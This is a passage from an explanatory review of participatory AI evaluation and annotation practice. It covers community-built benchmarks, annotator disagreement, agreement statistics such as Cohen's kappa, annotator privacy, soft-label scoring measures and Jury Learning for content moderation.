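- **Missingness:** pictures of Sri Lanka, an island, had no beaches.
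- **Specificity:** a sari came from the wrong region of India.
- **Coherence:** women wore jewellery at a press club in Pakistan, where women go to protest.
- **Connotation:** every man in the pictures of Pakistan had a beard, which suggested a Western stereotype.

Only the first is easy to check against a photograph. A benchmark that tested only landmarks would miss the other four, and an expert from abroad might miss them too. Even people from the same country lacked some of this knowledge. In the Pakistani workshop, participants from different regions learned from one another how people celebrate Nauroz. One of them had never heard of the holiday in Lahore or Karachi.

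The discussions also revealed disagreements that more knowledge would not settle. One Pakistani participant thought that images should show women in traditional dress because most women wear it. Another replied that at least one image in four could show a woman from "a modern society". A Kashmiri participant said that adding women in hijabs might make images more diverse elsewhere but made them less diverse where Muslims were the majority. A single diversity score would not have captured this difference between places.

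A thick evaluation shows developers why participants judged an image as they did, but it is hard to repeat on every new model because four-hour workshops are slow. Results from one group may also not apply to another, and the right answers change over time. One participant said that an image looked like Pakistan in the 1970s, and another said that women in Punjabi villages no longer covered their heads as her mother had. Qadri and colleagues therefore want to use thick evaluations alongside automatic tests, though they did not try to turn their own findings into an automatic test.

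### Turning a community's knowledge into a rubric

In *Evaluating AI-Generated Images of Cultural Artifacts with Community-Informed Rubrics*, Johnson, Sudharsan and colleagues (2026) asked community members only to define what to measure, which takes no technical training. The researchers built the measuring tool. They held hour-long online workshops with ten blind or partially sighted people in the UK, nine people from Tamil Nadu and eight from Kerala. Participants looked at images of objects from their own culture, or heard descriptions of them, and explained what was right or wrong.

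The researchers then wrote a checklist for each of six objects. A guide cane had to be a long stick with white sections and a tip at the bottom. It could not have a crooked handle, be a wooden walking stick or have stripes like a candy cane. An image passed only if it met every criterion.

For comparison, GPT-4o wrote its own checklists. Its list for the Kasavu saree from Kerala was similar to the community's. But GPT-4o required a braille notetaker, a device for reading and writing by touch, to have a display for visual feedback, which is no use to a blind person. Participants also expressed preferences that could not be derived from facts. Real notetakers come with either a standard or a braille keyboard, and blind participants wanted images to show the braille one because it emphasised tactile culture. Like Samiksha, the study did not include a comparison with human specialists. Specialists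 would surely have caught the mistake about the display, but they would have had no particular right to decide which keyboard the images should show.

The researchers kept the checklists simple by leaving out points of disagreement. Participants were divided over whether a cane with red reflective tape was acceptable, so the researchers left the tape out of the checklists. They acknowledge that this can favour the dominant view within a community. The checklist results matched the majority's judgement for over 80 per cent of the workshop images, but the researchers had also used those images to help develop the checklists.

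Next, the researchers had GPT-4o apply the checklists to 50 new images of each object and compared its verdicts with a team member's. They agreed on 78 to 88 per cent of images, but this is less impressive than it sounds because few images were acceptable. The last column below shows how often a rule that rejected every image would have agreed with the team member.

| Object | Images the team member accepted | Agreement with GPT-4o | Agreement with rejecting everything |
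|---|---|---|---|
| Guide cane | 40% | 84% | 60% |
| Braille notetaker | 8% | 82% | 92% |
| Pallanguzhi (board game) | 18% | 78% | 82% |
| Mridangam (drum) | 10% | 84% | 90% |
| Kasavu saree | 12% | 88% | 88% |
| Chundan Vallam (racing boat) | 0% | 83% | 100% |

GPT-4o did better than this rule only for the cane. The rule would be useless in practice because it could never find a good image, whereas GPT-4o recognised 87 per cent of the acceptable sarees. But it recognised only 22 per cent of the acceptable game boards, and it accepted 17 per cent of the boats although the team member had accepted none. It judged colour reliably but shape and arrangement poorly, including whether the dots formed valid braille. Participants considered many of the criteria it got wrong especially important. A team could still use such a checklist, but people would have to apply the difficult criteria.

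### Masakhane and WinoQueer

Masakhane began at a machine-learning meeting in 2019 as a translation project for African languages. *Participatory Research for Low-resourced Machine Translation* (2020) had contributors from Google Research, South Africa's Parliament and a Nigerian college of dental technology, among many other places. *Masakhane* (2020) credits the whole community as first author, using a symbol meaning "for all", and then lists members' names in random order.

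By February 2020, more than 25 contributors had published over 35 translation results for more than 29 languages, but the results were hard to find and compare. According to *Lanfrica* (2020), no public system recorded which test data each result had used. A researcher starting on Fon, for example, might repeat old work or compare two scores from different tests. Lanfrica's creators therefore started an online catalogue that anyone in the community could add to.

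Masakhane remains influential. In *A Cross-Community Agenda for Speech AI*, Teleki, Wenzel and colleagues (2026) recommend it as a model for speech technology, along with the Māori project that kept control of its recordings. They also mention a newer option, which is to use a Mozilla Data Collective feature that lets communities charge for their data.

Felkner, Jang and colleagues (2023) used participation more narrowly in *WinoQueer*. They asked 295 LGBTQ+ people which stereotypes had harmed them, then combined the answers with sentence templates to make 45,540 pairs. One sentence in a pair might say that LGBTQ people are sinful, and the other that heterosexual people are. The score is the percentage of pairs in which a model assigns the stereotype a higher probability, so 50 means no preference. The 20 models they tested, all small by today's standards, averaged 66.5.

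The survey made the test more detailed than earlier ones that treated being queer as a single category. For instance, average bias was highest in sentences about asexual people, at about 76. But most respondents were American, and older people and several ethnic minorities were underrepresented. Respondents supplied the stereotypes, while the researchers chose the templates and the scoring.

Further training on tweets about LGBTQ+ topics brought the average for 16 models down to 49.5, almost exactly the ideal. But individual scores ranged from about 37 to 70, so some models were still biased in one direction and others in the opposite direction. Felkner and colleagues warn that even a good score does not show that a model is free of these stereotypes. The test is also dated because it relies on the probabilities models assign to ready-made sentences, which developers of closed models often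 do not make available. These probabilities are little guide to how a chatbot would answer a gay teenager asking for advice. Samiksha and the image checklists assess what models produce, which makes them more relevant but harder to score automatically.

### Inferring a community's views without asking

A faster alternative to workshops may be to learn a community's views from what its members have already posted. *CommunityBench* (Lin and Wei, 2026) tried this with 6,919 Reddit communities. A language model summarised each community's most popular posts as a profile of its values. The researchers then used votes on comments to estimate which replies the community preferred, and tested whether 17 models could predict this from the profile. The best model picked the preferred reply from about four options 40 per cent of the time, compared with roughly 25 per cent for guessing.

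No community project comes close to this scale, and a team could update the test by collecting newer posts. But nobody asked members whether the profile described them or whether they wanted to be part of a benchmark. A comment may have been popular only because it was early or funny. Reddit also does not publish separate counts of upvotes and downvotes, so the researchers had to estimate them. A low score might therefore mean that a model misunderstands the community, or that votes are a poor record of its values.

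The models did worst on small communities, which are also the most likely to need a test of their own. In another task, models had to identify a community from a question, some replies and the pattern of votes. DeepSeek-V3 kept 94 per cent of its accuracy when the researchers removed the votes, so it was probably relying on the topic or on posts it had seen in training. CommunityBench is a reasonable test of how well a model predicts what Reddit users will vote for, but it cannot replace asking people what they want from a system, since they may want something that nobody has posted yet.

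### Pay, ownership and upkeep

*Can Data Work be Reparative?* (Chandhiramowuli, Wang and Taylor, 2026) is the fullest account of a team trying to share control of a test. The researchers followed Tattle, an Indian organisation that builds tools against online abuse, for eight months, and one of them also worked on its projects. In 2024, Tattle brought together 23 people, including social workers, journalists and psychologists, to write 2,000 Hindi prompts for testing whether models respond safely to hate and sexual violence. Contributors could influence the categories as well as the prompts. They argued that "sex-related crimes" should become "sexual violence". In a related project, a list of slurs, contributors added a label for insults that demean a profession, because some of the words also attack sex workers.

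Tattle paid 1,200 rupees an hour, about ten times the usual rate for data work in India, and later distributed unspent money as a bonus. The Indian participants in the image study received 500 rupees for an hour-long workshop, and those in the UK received £75. Even if all 23 of Tattle's contributors had attended all six workshops, their pay would have come to less than 190 rupees, or about $2, per prompt. Tattle nevertheless learned that its approach looked expensive and that it was unlikely to win funding for a larger dataset.

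Ownership was harder to settle than pay. Tattle wondered whether to give its slur list to social media companies, charge them for it, or share any income with contributors. Most contributors thought Tattle should decide, and several were willing to give companies the list for free if it protected even a few people. One wanted contributors to have more control. Many, including journalists who had faced physical violence, had more pressing concerns than the governance of a dataset. A team should therefore offer people a say in what happens to the test without assuming they will want to help govern it for years.

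None of the papers on Samiksha, the image checklists or WinoQueer describes giving participants control over the finished test. Johnson and colleagues acknowledge that theirs was a consultation. The Samiksha team plans to involve the health organisations more regularly, and to pay them, as the project grows.

Somebody also has to keep the test current. New slurs appear constantly, so Tattle's list loses value without regular additions. Samiksha's questions about government schemes will go out of date faster than a description of a traditional drum. Any published test may end up in the training data of the models it assesses. A team can delay this by keeping some questions private, but the community then needs someone it trusts to hold them.

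The health service should settle all this before anyone writes a question. It could agree with local organisations on who may use the test and who can withdraw it, and set aside money to pay a small group to revise it each year. A chatbot company that wanted to use the questions could pay a fee towards that work, but the service should not count on this, because Tattle has not found a funder or a platform willing to support such an arrangement.

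## Collecting judgements and telling disagreement from error

After recruiting annotators, the news website could ask them "Do you personally find this comment hateful?", or it could give them a set of rules and ask whether the comment breaks them. A six-to-four split on the personal question may show that readers hold different views, whereas the same split on the question about rules probably means that some annotators misapplied the rules or that the rules are unclear.

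### Asking for an opinion or a ruling

Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021) call the personal approach descriptive and the rule-based approach prescriptive in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*. Descriptive instructions suit a team that wants to know what different people believe, while prescriptive instructions suit one that needs a model to apply a single policy consistently. The website could use both, first asking readers and the groups under attack what they find hateful, then writing a policy and paying annotators to apply it. Röttger and colleagues object to instructions that don't commit to either approach, because the resulting labels don't clearly record people's beliefs or follow a consistent rule.

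In one experiment, 60 people labelled the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not. Twenty gave their personal view, twenty used detailed guidelines to judge whether each post met the criteria for hate speech, and twenty answered that same question with only a short definition. On average, annotators agreed 74 per cent of the time when giving personal views, 94 per cent with the guidelines and 73 per cent with the definition. The people given the short definition also tended to disagree about the same posts as those giving personal views. A team that writes a two-line definition of hate speech may therefore collect personal opinions while believing it has set a standard.

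The 94 per cent shows that people can apply the same rule, but not that the rule is a good one. Aroyo and Welty complained that strict guidelines push annotators into choices they do not believe in. Prescriptive instructions are meant to do this, and it does no harm as long as nobody presents the labels as public opinion. Somebody still has to choose the rule, and Röttger and colleagues warn that this can leave out minority views, but because the rule is written down, people can read it and object. The rule will also have gaps, because no document can settle every case, even one as long as Facebook's guidelines for moderators, which ran to 300 pages in 2021.

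Small changes in the question matter too. Fleisig and colleagues describe an experiment in which annotators judged either whether an outfit matched a description or whether it broke a dress code based on that description. They were less likely to say that it broke the code than that it matched the description, perhaps because they did not want to get someone into trouble. The website might also get different answers to "Does this comment contain an insult?" and "Does this comment break our rule against insults?" It should ask the question that matches how it will use the answers, and tell annotators what that use is. In a survey of workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks, over two-thirds thought that knowing the purpose of the labelling would help them.

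### Cohen's kappa

Teams usually check their labels with a measure of inter-annotator agreement. The simplest is the percentage of items on which two annotators agree, but annotators who guess will also agree sometimes. Cohen's kappa, published in 1960, corrects for this chance agreement.

Suppose two annotators, Ana and Ben, label 100 comments.

| | Ben: toxic | Ben: not toxic |
|---|---|---|
| Ana: toxic | 20 | 10 |
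| Ana: not toxic | 10 | 60 |

They agree on 80 comments, so the observed agreement is 0.80. Each of them called 30 per cent of the comments toxic. If they had handed out their labels at random in those proportions, both would have said "toxic" 0.3 × 0.3 = 9 per cent of the time and "not toxic" 0.7 × 0.7 = 49 per cent of the time. The agreement expected by chance is therefore 0.58. Kappa is the agreement beyond chance, divided by the most there could have been:

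kappa = (observed − chance) / (1 − chance) = (0.80 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58) ≈ 0.52

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance, and a negative value means less than chance. Many researchers would call 0.52 "moderate", but James (2026), in *Counting on Consensus*, notes that there is no universal agreement on where such labels begin and end. Fleiss' kappa can be used with more than two annotators, and Krippendorff's alpha also allows for missing ratings.

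The same table could have come about in different ways. Perhaps Ana and Ben hold identical views, under which about 24 of the comments are toxic, but each clicks the wrong button on roughly 11 comments in 100. They would then disagree on about 20. Or perhaps neither makes mistakes, but only Ana thinks that quoting a slur is toxic, only Ben thinks that insulting a politician is, and there are ten comments of each kind. Kappa is 0.52 in both cases. Better training might reduce the errors in the first case, but in the second it would only teach one of them to answer as the other does.

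Kappa also depends on how common each label is. Suppose Ana and Ben agree that one of 100 comments is toxic and 93 are not, and disagree on the other six, with each calling three of them toxic. They agree 94 per cent of the time, but they would agree 92 per cent of the time by chance, so kappa is only about 0.22. That is close to the 0.20 that Röttger and colleagues reported for people giving personal views, whose raw agreement was just 74 per cent. James mentions an alternative, Gwet's AC1, that is more stable when one label dominates, and recommends publishing confidence intervals and examining the pattern of disagreements. A table like the one above takes up little room and gives readers more information than kappa alone.

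### Where disagreement comes from

Xu and Jurgens sort the causes of disagreement into the text, the task and the annotator.

Annotators may disagree because the text is unclear. Khurana and colleagues give the example "Wow, they are such a great community", which could be praise or sarcasm. Annotators who see the comment alone have to guess, but seeing the thread may make the meaning clear.

The task may be unclear even if the text is clear. In a sentence beginning "Berlin decided", an annotator asked to label names could mark Berlin as a place or as an organisation, because the city's name stands for a government, so the guidelines have to specify which label to use. People also differ more on a fine-grained scale than on a yes-or-no question, and the order of the items can change their answers.

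Annotators may also differ in lasting ways, such as in their moral values. Some differences are easy to mistake for incompetence. Fleisig and colleagues cite research on Venezuelan workers whose image labels looked wrong to the client because some of the English words they had to use covered a slightly different set of objects from the Spanish translations.

Xu and Jurgens also count tiredness and rushing as annotator factors. They separate lasting patterns from random variation, since a team can learn about an annotator's views only from lasting patterns. Causes of disagreement also combine. For example, a sarcastic comment is ambiguous when annotators are asked whether its author is hostile, but not when they are asked whether it mentions a religion.

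Finding the cause of a disagreement is useful because different causes need different remedies. Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, recommend better training and quality control when people misunderstand the task, clearer wording when a policy is ambiguous, and deliberation when people hold different values. A majority vote treats all three causes alike. They admit that ambiguity and values are hard to separate, because clarifying a rule often means taking sides. For example, when the website decides whether its ban on slurs covers quotation, it sides with either Ana or Ben.

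### Giving people the same item twice

Ana and Ben could label the comments again to test the two explanations of their table. If they differ only through random slips, Ana's new labels will match her old ones on about 80 comments, no more than her old ones matched Ben's. If they differ only through settled views, her new labels will match her old ones on all 100.

In *Consistency is Key*, Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues (2023) had 16 American crowd workers label 50 texts for each of four tasks, then label them again two weeks later. The workers gave the same answer 74 per cent of the time, and even the most consistent worker did so only 81.5 per cent of the time. Different workers agreed with each other 67 per cent of the time.

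On the offensive-language task, agreement was 74 per cent when the same person judged a text twice and 68 per cent between different people. The two figures would have been about equal if there were no lasting differences between annotators. The six-point gap therefore indicates settled differences in view, but it is smaller than one might expect from the perspectivist literature. Much of the apparent disagreement over contested texts could come from individuals judging the same text inconsistently. But the study was small, and the researchers chose texts on which earlier annotators had disagreed, so people are probably more consistent about ordinary comments.

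An inconsistent annotator may be torn rather than careless. Abercrombie and colleagues suggested that, with repeat labels, low agreement between people who were each consistent would indicate different perspectives, while low agreement on both measures would indicate an ambiguous text or poor work. To test this, two researchers classified the items as subjective, ambiguous or straightforward. Their classifications had no significant relationship with the agreement figures, and they struggled to agree with each other (kappa between 0.02 and 0.47, depending on the task). Repeat labels can show how much disagreement persists, but nobody has yet shown that they can separate an ambiguous text from a careless annotator.

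Few teams check whether annotators give the same label when shown an item again. Abercrombie and colleagues found 56 papers that reported this check among the more than 80,000 in the main archive for language technology. Most of the 56 appear to have repeated items within one session, when annotators may remember their first answer. The website could show annotators a tenth of its comments again after two weeks, which would add 10 per cent to the cost of the labels.

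### Control items and written reasons

A team can also include items whose answer nobody would reasonably dispute, and judge annotators on those alone. Annotators who fail them are probably not reading, but those who pass can be given some trust when they disagree with the majority elsewhere. Fleisig and colleagues recommend this because it removes poor work without removing disagreement. The items have to be very plain, though. *Understanding and Predicting Human Label Variation in Natural Language Inference through Explanation* (2023) describes a plan to use 12 items on which the original annotators had been unanimous, but reports that new annotators varied even on items like these.

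That study also asked people to explain their answers. They had to say whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and could choose more than one option. In 83 per cent of responses they chose just one, so the study concluded that much of the variation was between people who had each settled on a single answer. But on the same kind of task, Abercrombie's annotators repeated their own answers only 73 per cent of the time. The texts were different, so the results do not contradict each other, but an annotator who chooses a single answer may still choose a different one two weeks later.

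Written reasons are most useful for finding misunderstandings. If an annotator writes "this isn't toxic because the writer is quoting someone", the toxicity rule needs a sentence about quotation. If the reason is about a different comment, the annotator has made a mistake. *VariErr NLI* (2024) also collects judgements on whether each explanation makes its label valid, so an unusual label can still count as valid.

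Oesterling and colleagues note that reasons are expensive to collect and not always true, because people often cannot say accurately how they reached a decision and may justify it afterwards. They propose inferring the reasons from the labels instead. Their software marks each text with the relevant concepts from a list of 483, such as "ammunition", and fits a simple model to each annotator's labels. The model assumes that a text is safe unless it mentions something that this annotator tends to mark as unsafe. Comparing two people's models shows where they disagree. The models predicted the labels of LLM annotators with over 80 per cent accuracy. But the concepts mostly record what a text mentions, so this method could easily miss the dispute over quoted slurs, since the slur appears whether the writer uses it or quotes it.

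### Comparing groups and asking experts

Random slips should affect every group about equally. If members of a group under attack call a comment hateful much more often than other annotators do, carelessness is an unlikely explanation. In *Perspectivist approaches to natural language processing*, Frenda, Abercrombie and colleagues (2024) describe a project in which raters who identified as African American, as LGBTQ or as neither re-rated part of the Civil Comments data. Ratings differed significantly between the groups.

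Another project in the survey, on tweets about Brexit, compared the judgements of three Muslim immigrants in the UK with those of three researchers from Western backgrounds. The project aimed to represent the targets of abuse, but the groups were too small to show how the two communities differ. Finding no difference between groups is also only weak evidence that disagreement came from carelessness, because people within a group can disagree as sincerely as people in different groups.

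Expert review is best kept for items that cheaper checks leave unexplained. The right expert depends on the problem. Whoever wrote the rules can say whether they cover quotation, while someone from the targeted group is more likely to know whether a word is an insult. Abercrombie's reviewers could not agree on what was "subjective", so the website would do better to ask its experts a narrower question, such as "Which rule did this annotator misread?" It should also be wary of asking its own engineers, since Fleisig and colleagues cite interviews in which machine-learning practitioners could not tell minority opinions from failures to follow the instructions.

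### What existing datasets record

Outsiders cannot run any of these checks if a team publishes only the majority label. Frenda and colleagues surveyed research that keeps the individual labels and listed 21 datasets that include them. More than half were about hate speech and other unwanted language, but others covered tasks that people usually consider objective, including part-of-speech tagging.

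Only seven of the 21 datasets in the survey gave any information about the annotators. One of those seven recorded only gender, and another only that the annotators were native English speakers. For the other 14, a researcher can see that people disagreed but not whether they disagreed along social lines. The survey found much of its material through a public appeal in 2022, so it may have missed some datasets. More have appeared since, and Xu and Jurgens list 24 that describe their annotators, 19 of them from 2023 or later. They were looking for datasets of this kind, so their list does not show that the practice has become normal.

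DICES (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023, *DICES Dataset*) is among the most thorough such datasets. It contains conversations in which people tried to provoke a chatbot into saying something unsafe. One part, DICES-350, is the set of 350 conversations that Pandita and colleagues used in their simulations. Its 123 American raters each checked every conversation for harm, bias, misinformation and other problems, answering "yes", "no" or "unsure". The researchers aimed for equal numbers of raters in 12 groups defined by age and ethnicity. A trust and safety expert also rated every conversation, so users can compare the crowd's ratings with a conventional gold label.

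Aroyo and colleagues excluded 19 raters (15 per cent) from their analysis for poor work. Some had finished suspiciously quickly, and some had given every conversation the same label. These are reasonable warning signs, but they would also flag a fast reader or a person with a very high threshold for harm. The dataset lists the excluded raters, so others can check whether leaving them out changes a result. The exclusions also left the groups uneven, with 49 raters from Generation Z and 27 from Generation X or older. Each person rated each conversation only once, so researchers cannot use DICES to measure how consistent each rater was with themselves.

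An item can have many raters without dividing them deeply. *Are we chasing ghosts?* (2026) compares four datasets and reports that many items in the two on toxicity and hate speech split annotators into opposing camps, while most items in DICES do not.

A newer safety benchmark, *Pluralis v0.1* (2026), uses more prescriptive instructions. Annotators judge whether a model's response to an image and a question encourages harm or illegal acts, given the laws and customs of a particular country. They can answer "unsure", and they consult written standards for borderline cases. They judge cultural appropriateness separately. These instructions let the standard differ between countries but discourage personal opinions within each one, so the labels will be less useful than those in DICES for studying how people in the same country disagree. Outside companies recruited most of the annotators, and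 *Pluralis v0.1* describes them only as far as the available data allowed. A team that hires a contractor should specify in the contract what information it needs about the annotators.

### Does perspectivism dignify bad work?

Valette (2024), in *What Does Perspectivism Mean?*, argues that perspectivists have misunderstood what they are measuring. Annotation is production-line work, usually repetitive, solitary and badly paid. These conditions can cause variation in the labels, and researchers who treat that variation as a set of valuable viewpoints will have no reason to improve the conditions. Valette notes that perspectivists condemn merging labels in their manifesto but mention low pay only in a footnote. Researchers who want to know what annotators sincerely think should also ask whether they were tired, worried or hungry.

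Abercrombie's results partly support Valette's complaint, since they show how unstable a single label can be. But poor conditions cannot fully explain the instability. Abercrombie and colleagues paid above the living wage, kept the task short and accepted only workers with perfect approval ratings, yet those workers still contradicted themselves on a quarter of the items. Merging the labels would not help exhausted annotators either. To check whether people become less consistent late in a shift, a team needs each individual label and the time it was given, which majority votes do not preserve. Valette's complaint justifies recording working conditions and paying people properly, but it does not justify discarding their answers.

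Valette would go further and replace much annotation with better-paid analytical work. Annotators could read many posts by one author instead of isolated sentences, or researchers could use texts that already have labels, such as reviews with star ratings. More context would probably reduce disagreement caused by unclear texts. However, comments do not come with hatefulness ratings, and two people who have read everything an author has written can still disagree about whether to remove one post.

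Valette also objects that perspectivism confuses sincerity with truth, since an annotator may honestly believe something false. This is a fair criticism of the grander claims, including those of Aroyo and Welty, but most perspectivists do not hold that every question is open. Khurana and colleagues say that a system should first recognise whether an item has more than one valid answer. They consider a call to exclude a group from society, with a slur in place of the group's name, to be plainly hate speech, and they think an annotator who disagrees is wrong.

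Whoever decides which questions have one correct answer can also put questions in that group because disagreement about them is inconvenient. One safeguard is for the team to write down, before seeing any labels, what would show that an answer is wrong. For "Does this comment give the wrong date for the election?", that is the official date, and for "Does this comment break rule 4?", it is the text of the rule. If the team cannot name a similar check for "Is this comment hateful?", it should not count the minority's answers as errors.

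### The privacy cost

Most of these checks require the website to link each person's answers, and some require it to identify the person. *On Releasing Annotator-Level Labels and Information in Datasets* (2021) urges teams to publish each annotator's labels, preferably anonymously, and to add annotators' social characteristics where they can do so responsibly. Aroyo and colleagues asked raters for consent and let them answer "prefer not to say" to every personal question.

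Removing names may not be enough to keep raters anonymous. The 104 raters whom Aroyo and colleagues kept fall into two genders, five ethnic categories and three age groups. These form 30 combinations with an average of three or four people in each, so some combinations may well describe a single person. If that person's colleague knew they had taken part, the colleague could look up everything they had called unsafe.

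The risk of publishing individual labels depends on who the annotators are. *Clinical Uncertainty Impacts Machine Learning Evaluations* (2025) argues that the risk is usually low for medical annotators, because they are mostly professionals who have agreed to take part, and identifying them would take considerable effort. The same may not be true of the website's annotators, who were recruited because strangers had been abusing them. An abuser would have a motive to put in the effort to identify them, and in some places a record of someone's sexual orientation could expose that person to discrimination.

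The website's operators can reduce the danger by collecting less personal information. Broad demographic traits are poor predictors of individual judgements, so they need not collect all of them. *When the Majority is Wrong* (2023) reports that answers to a survey about people's online preferences were very useful for predicting their ratings. Such questions are also less intrusive than questions about sexuality. The operators should first choose which groups to compare, then collect only the characteristics needed for those comparisons and store names separately from labels.

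The website will still need a code for each annotator to check whether that person's answers are consistent. But the code links all of a person's answers, so someone who recognises one of them, perhaps from a distinctive written reason, can read the rest. For its most exposed annotators, the website could publish only group totals and let outside researchers examine the individual labels under a confidentiality agreement. Fewer people could then check the website's work, but that seems justified to protect people who took part because they had already been targets.

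## Scoring a system when several answers are acceptable

The news website must now choose between two filters. For the comment that six of ten annotators called toxic, the first filter gives toxicity a probability of 0.95 and the second gives it 0.60. Accuracy only measures whether the most likely label matches the gold label, so both filters count as correct. But the second filter matches the annotators' split exactly, whereas the first gives a probability of only 0.05 to the answer that the other four chose.

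### Measures that use the soft label

To tell the filters apart, the website can compare their probabilities with the soft label, which is 0.6 for "toxic" and 0.4 for "not toxic". One common way to do this is cross-entropy. For each answer, multiply the share of annotators who gave it by the natural logarithm of the filter's probability for it, then add the results and reverse the sign:

cross-entropy = −Σ (share of annotators × ln of predicted probability)

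First filter: −(0.6 × ln 0.95 + 0.4 × ln 0.05) ≈ 1.23

Second filter: −(0.6 × ln 0.60 + 0.4 × ln 0.40) ≈ 0.67

Lower is better. Nearly all of the first filter's penalty comes from the 0.05 it gave to "not toxic".

The lowest possible cross-entropy is 0.67 on this comment and 0 on a comment whose annotators all agree. Average cross-entropy therefore depends partly on how much annotators disagree about the test comments, so a good score on one dataset might be poor on another.

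Xu and Jurgens cite a 2024 analysis by Rizzi and colleagues that found other faults in cross-entropy, including asymmetry. Predictions of 0.30 and 0.90 are equally far from the annotators' 0.60, but they score 0.87 and 0.98. Cross-entropy also penalises extreme confidence so heavily that a few comments can dominate the average. If the first filter had predicted 0.999 instead of 0.95, its score would have risen from 1.23 to 2.76.

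Several other measures compare the two distributions more directly.

| Measure | What it computes | Filter at 0.95 | Filter at 0.60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan distance | Sum of the absolute differences between shares and probabilities | 0.70 | 0 |
| Soft Brier score | Sum of the squared differences | 0.245 | 0 |
| Jensen–Shannon divergence | Average divergence of the two distributions from their midpoint | 0.14 | 0 |
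| Soft accuracy | Overlap between the two distributions | 0.65 | 1 |

*Ensemble Diversity Optimization for Subjective Supervision* (2026) uses Manhattan distance alongside the soft Brier score, which penalises one large miss more than several small ones. In *Training and Evaluating with Human Label Variation*, Kurniawan, Mistica and colleagues (2025) proposed soft accuracy because it is easy to interpret. On this measure, the first filter got 65 per cent of the annotators' distribution right. They warn that Jensen–Shannon divergence can make a poor prediction look good. If annotators split evenly and a system predicts a 20–80 split, its soft accuracy is 0.7, but it scores more than 0.9 on the divergence when that is rescaled so that 1 is perfect.

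For ratings on a scale, a measure should also account for the order of the ratings. If everyone rates a reply 1 out of 6 for sarcasm, predicting 2 is a smaller mistake than predicting 6. Manhattan distance treats the two mistakes alike, but Wasserstein distance is 1 for the first and 5 for the second. *BoN Appetit Team at LeWiDi-2025* (2025) explains Wasserstein distance as the least "work" needed to turn one distribution into the other, where work is the amount moved times how far it is moved.

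Manhattan distance has its own weakness when there are few annotators. Suppose that 20 per cent of readers find a type of comment toxic, and a website asks three readers about each one. About half the time, none of the three will call it toxic. A filter that always predicts 0.20, the correct figure, will have an average Manhattan distance of 0.41 from these small samples. A filter that always predicts 0 will average 0.40, so it will look slightly better even though it ignores the minority. Cross-entropy would favour the correct filter, but neither measure is safe to use alone.

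Pastor and Oostdijk point out that a model can also get an undeservedly high score on contested items by predicting about 0.5 for everything, because the votes on those items are close to even. They therefore also check whether a model ranks contested items above items people agree on, and whether its probabilities match the votes on the agreed items. A model that always predicts 0.5 fails both checks.

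### Scoring each annotator's answer

A filter can match the soft label perfectly and still be wrong about how most of the annotators labelled the comment. Suppose six of ten annotators called a comment toxic. If the filter predicts that six did, but picks the four who did not and only two of those who did, it gets the split right but is wrong about eight of the ten annotators.

Per-annotator scores detect this by comparing each prediction with that annotator's own answer. For yes-or-no labels, the score is usually the share of answers the system got wrong, and for ratings it is the average distance from the annotator's rating. The website's operators need these scores if they want to know how the targets of abuse would judge a comment, but the soft label is enough if they only want to know how divisive the comment is.

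### Three families of models

Xu and Jurgens sort the models that learn from disagreement into three families, according to what they assume about the annotators.

The oldest family assumes that each item has one true label, which nobody can see, and that annotators differ because they make mistakes. Dawid and Skene introduced the standard version in 1979. It gives each annotator a table of error rates, such as how often they say "toxic" when the truth is "not toxic". The probability of the votes on one comment is then:

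P(votes) = Σ over possible true labels z [ P(z) × Π over annotators j P(answer of j | z, error rates of j) ]

Since the true labels are unknown, the method estimates them, uses those estimates to calculate each annotator's error rate, uses the error rates to improve the label estimates, and repeats. The final label can differ from the majority's. If the six annotators who called our comment toxic were right 60 per cent of the time and the other four 90 per cent, and both labels were equally likely beforehand, the odds would be 576 to 1 that the comment was not toxic. This is useful when some annotators are careless, but a sincere annotator who regularly disagrees with the majority may look like a careless one, and the model would then give that person's votes less weight.

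A second family, which includes a 2022 model by Davani and colleagues, drops the single truth and trains a predictor for every annotator. All the predictors share one component, f, that turns the text of a comment x into numbers, and each annotator j has a separate final part, g:

P(annotator j says "toxic") = g_j(f(x))

Training a separate predictor for each annotator assumes that each person labels consistently enough for the predictor to learn from their own answers. This approach works best with a few annotators who have each labelled many items. With thousands of annotators who have each labelled twenty comments, each predictor would have very little to learn from.

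The third family handles large crowds better by describing each annotator with a short list of numbers, called an embedding. One function, φ, combines the embedding e_j with the comment, and a step called softmax turns the results into probabilities:

P(answer of annotator j) = softmax(φ(f(x), e_j))

The assumption is that people differ in a limited number of ways, so the model can learn about one person from others who answer similarly. When that assumption is wrong, the model may make an unusual person look more typical than they are.

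### Jury Learning

The best-known use of annotator embeddings is Jury Learning, by Gordon and colleagues. They argue that a predicted 60–40 split is of little use to a website operator, who also needs to know who disagrees and why. Their system therefore lets the operator decide whose views count.

The system learned from 107,620 social media comments, each rated by five people from 0 (not toxic) to 4. A total of 17,280 people took part. The operator sets the make-up of a twelve-person jury by characteristics such as gender, race or political affiliation. The system then picks annotators who fit, predicts how each would rate a new comment, and averages the twelve predictions. It repeats this with 100 different juries of the same make-up and takes the median. The comment counts as toxic if the median is 1 or more.

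The system can also show an operator the smallest change to the jury that would reverse the verdict. Suppose it predicts that women would rate a comment 1.5 on average and men 0.6. A jury of six women and six men would average 1.05, which counts as toxic. Replacing one woman with a man would lower the average to 0.975, and the comment would stay up.

Most of the system's improvement over a standard model came from information about individuals. On new comments, the standard model's predictions of each person's rating were off by 0.90 on average. The error was 0.81 for a version given only the person's group memberships, and 0.61 for the full version.

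Gordon and colleagues also asked moderators from Discord and Reddit to design juries for an imaginary platform. The 16 juries they could analyse had 2.9 times as many non-White members as the training data would have implied, and 31.5 times as many non-binary members. Using these juries instead of a standard model changed 13.6 per cent of decisions, mostly on comments that had divided annotators more than usual. The experiment shows that the choice of jury matters, but not that the new decisions were better, because there was no agreed standard to check them against.

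Gordon and colleagues acknowledge that the operator chooses the jury in their system, whereas no one person does in a court. They warn that an operator could leave out a group that matters or put racists on the jury, and that a platform might use the jury to avoid blame for its own decisions. They recommend publishing the jury's make-up, and in their example scenario the operator agrees on it with members of the community.

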